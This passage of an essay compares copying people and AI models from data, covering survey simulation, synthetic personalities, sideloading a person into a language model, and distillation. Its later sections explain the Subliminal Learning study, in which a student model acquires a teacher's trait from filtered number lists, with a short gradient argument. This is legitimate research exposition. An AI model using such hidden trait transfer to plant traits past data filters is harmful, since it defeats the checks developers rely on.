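Many purposes do not require predictions about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a group's answers to a survey question will be distributed. The system uses no interviews or records of individuals and can run on a laptop. The measure of error is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If 60 per cent of a group say yes and the system predicts 55 per cent, the distance is 0.05.

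The system's average distance was 0.045 on new questions from survey series it had seen in training. Using the national result for every group gave 0.056, and a statistical model with demographic data gave 0.051. On questions from outside those series, the system's distance was 0.047, but two of Anthropic's general-purpose models did better after seeing a few examples, with distances of 0.037 and 0.033.

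These errors are small, but they don't measure how well the system would predict one person. If exactly 60 per cent of the people in Anna's group say yes, a forecast of 60 per cent has a distance of zero, but her own answer is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in an average.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which discusses building twins from existing social and economic surveys, accepts that every twin loses information about its human. It requires only that each twin behave as a similar person might have, and that the twins resemble real people in their overall statistics. That may be enough for a company testing a new product, but a friend who missed Anna would not be satisfied with a similar person.

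A model can learn a great deal about how people usually choose from a very large number of people who each contribute very little data. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that one group trained a language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. This is fewer than 200 choices per person, which would be a thin record of any one of them.

### Sideloading

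Turchin's sideloading project instead uses a large amount of data about one person. A language model receives a book-length description of a living person, including facts, memories and opinions. The person then corrects the model's answers and adds to the description. A description of 100,000 words would contain about 550,000 bits, 15 times as much as an average transcript in the interview study but less than 1 per cent of Turchin's 10 megabytes.

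This process allows new questions, which a finished record does not. If the model wrongly predicts that Anna would forgive a certain friend, she can correct it, which adds a fact that years of her chess games would never have revealed. The process works only while she is alive, and the theorems about asking the demonstrator have the same limitation.

Anna's approval would be a weak test of the result, because she may recognise herself in an answer that the model would have given for any chess player of her age. A better test would ask questions whose answers are not in the description and compare the copy with a generic imitation. *Identity from the Outside* also points out that questionnaires test a narrow kind of resemblance. They don't show whether a copy could pass for the person in a conversation, convince people who know them well, or keep resembling them over a long period.

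### Copying a model from its outputs

AI models are much easier to copy than people are. In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs to imitate it. The developer can ask the teacher millions of questions and, with full access, can also read the probabilities it assigns to its answers. If a teacher answers yes to a given question 70 per cent of the time, someone who sees only its answers needs about 84 of them to estimate this figure with a typical error of five percentage points, whereas reading the probabilities once gives the exact figure.

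Even under these conditions, a good average result does not guarantee a faithful copy. Li and Teng apply their theorem to distillation by treating the ideal predictor as the teacher and its approximation as the student. A student whose average loss is very close to the teacher's can still be much worse in rare environments. They note that students in earlier experiments likewise improved on average but did worse on small subgroups. Developers who compare only average scores would miss this, although, unlike Anna's biographer, they can question the teacher further about the rare cases.

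Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out any output that contained something else. They then trained a second copy of the original model on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. The model named the owl about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different original models.

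A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that both models start with the same parameters, and that a small change Δ to these parameters turns one of them into the teacher. For a given input, let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size s to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by about sJᵀJΔ. How far this step goes in the teacher's direction depends on

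$$\Delta \cdot \left(s\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,\Delta\right) = s\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even lists of numbers, can't push the student in the opposite direction from the change that made the teacher favour owls. If the two models start from different parameters, the same table J no longer describes both, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general theorem for a single small step. They also trained a small student network to imitate a teacher's responses to images of random noise, using only extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. When the student started from the same parameters as the teacher, it recognised more than half of a set of handwritten digits after this training, although it had never trained on any handwritten digits.

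The lists of numbers work a little like page references between two people who own the same novel. "Page 212, line 4" gives the other owner a whole sentence but is useless to anyone without the book. Similarly, a full description of the teacher is enormous, but its conditional complexity given the original model is small, and the student already has that model. This is an extreme case of prior knowledge substituting for data. It also goes further than imitation usually does, because the student's parameters, as well as its answers, move toward the teacher's.

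A language model and a person have no such shared starting point. A model could predict many of a stranger's opinions from a fifth of an interview because it had been trained on text about people in general. But nobody has a copy of Anna from before she learned to love complicated positions, so a model trained on her shopping lists could not acquire that preference in the way the student model acquired its preference for owls. The record would have to show the trait itself, or something that usually goes with it in other people.
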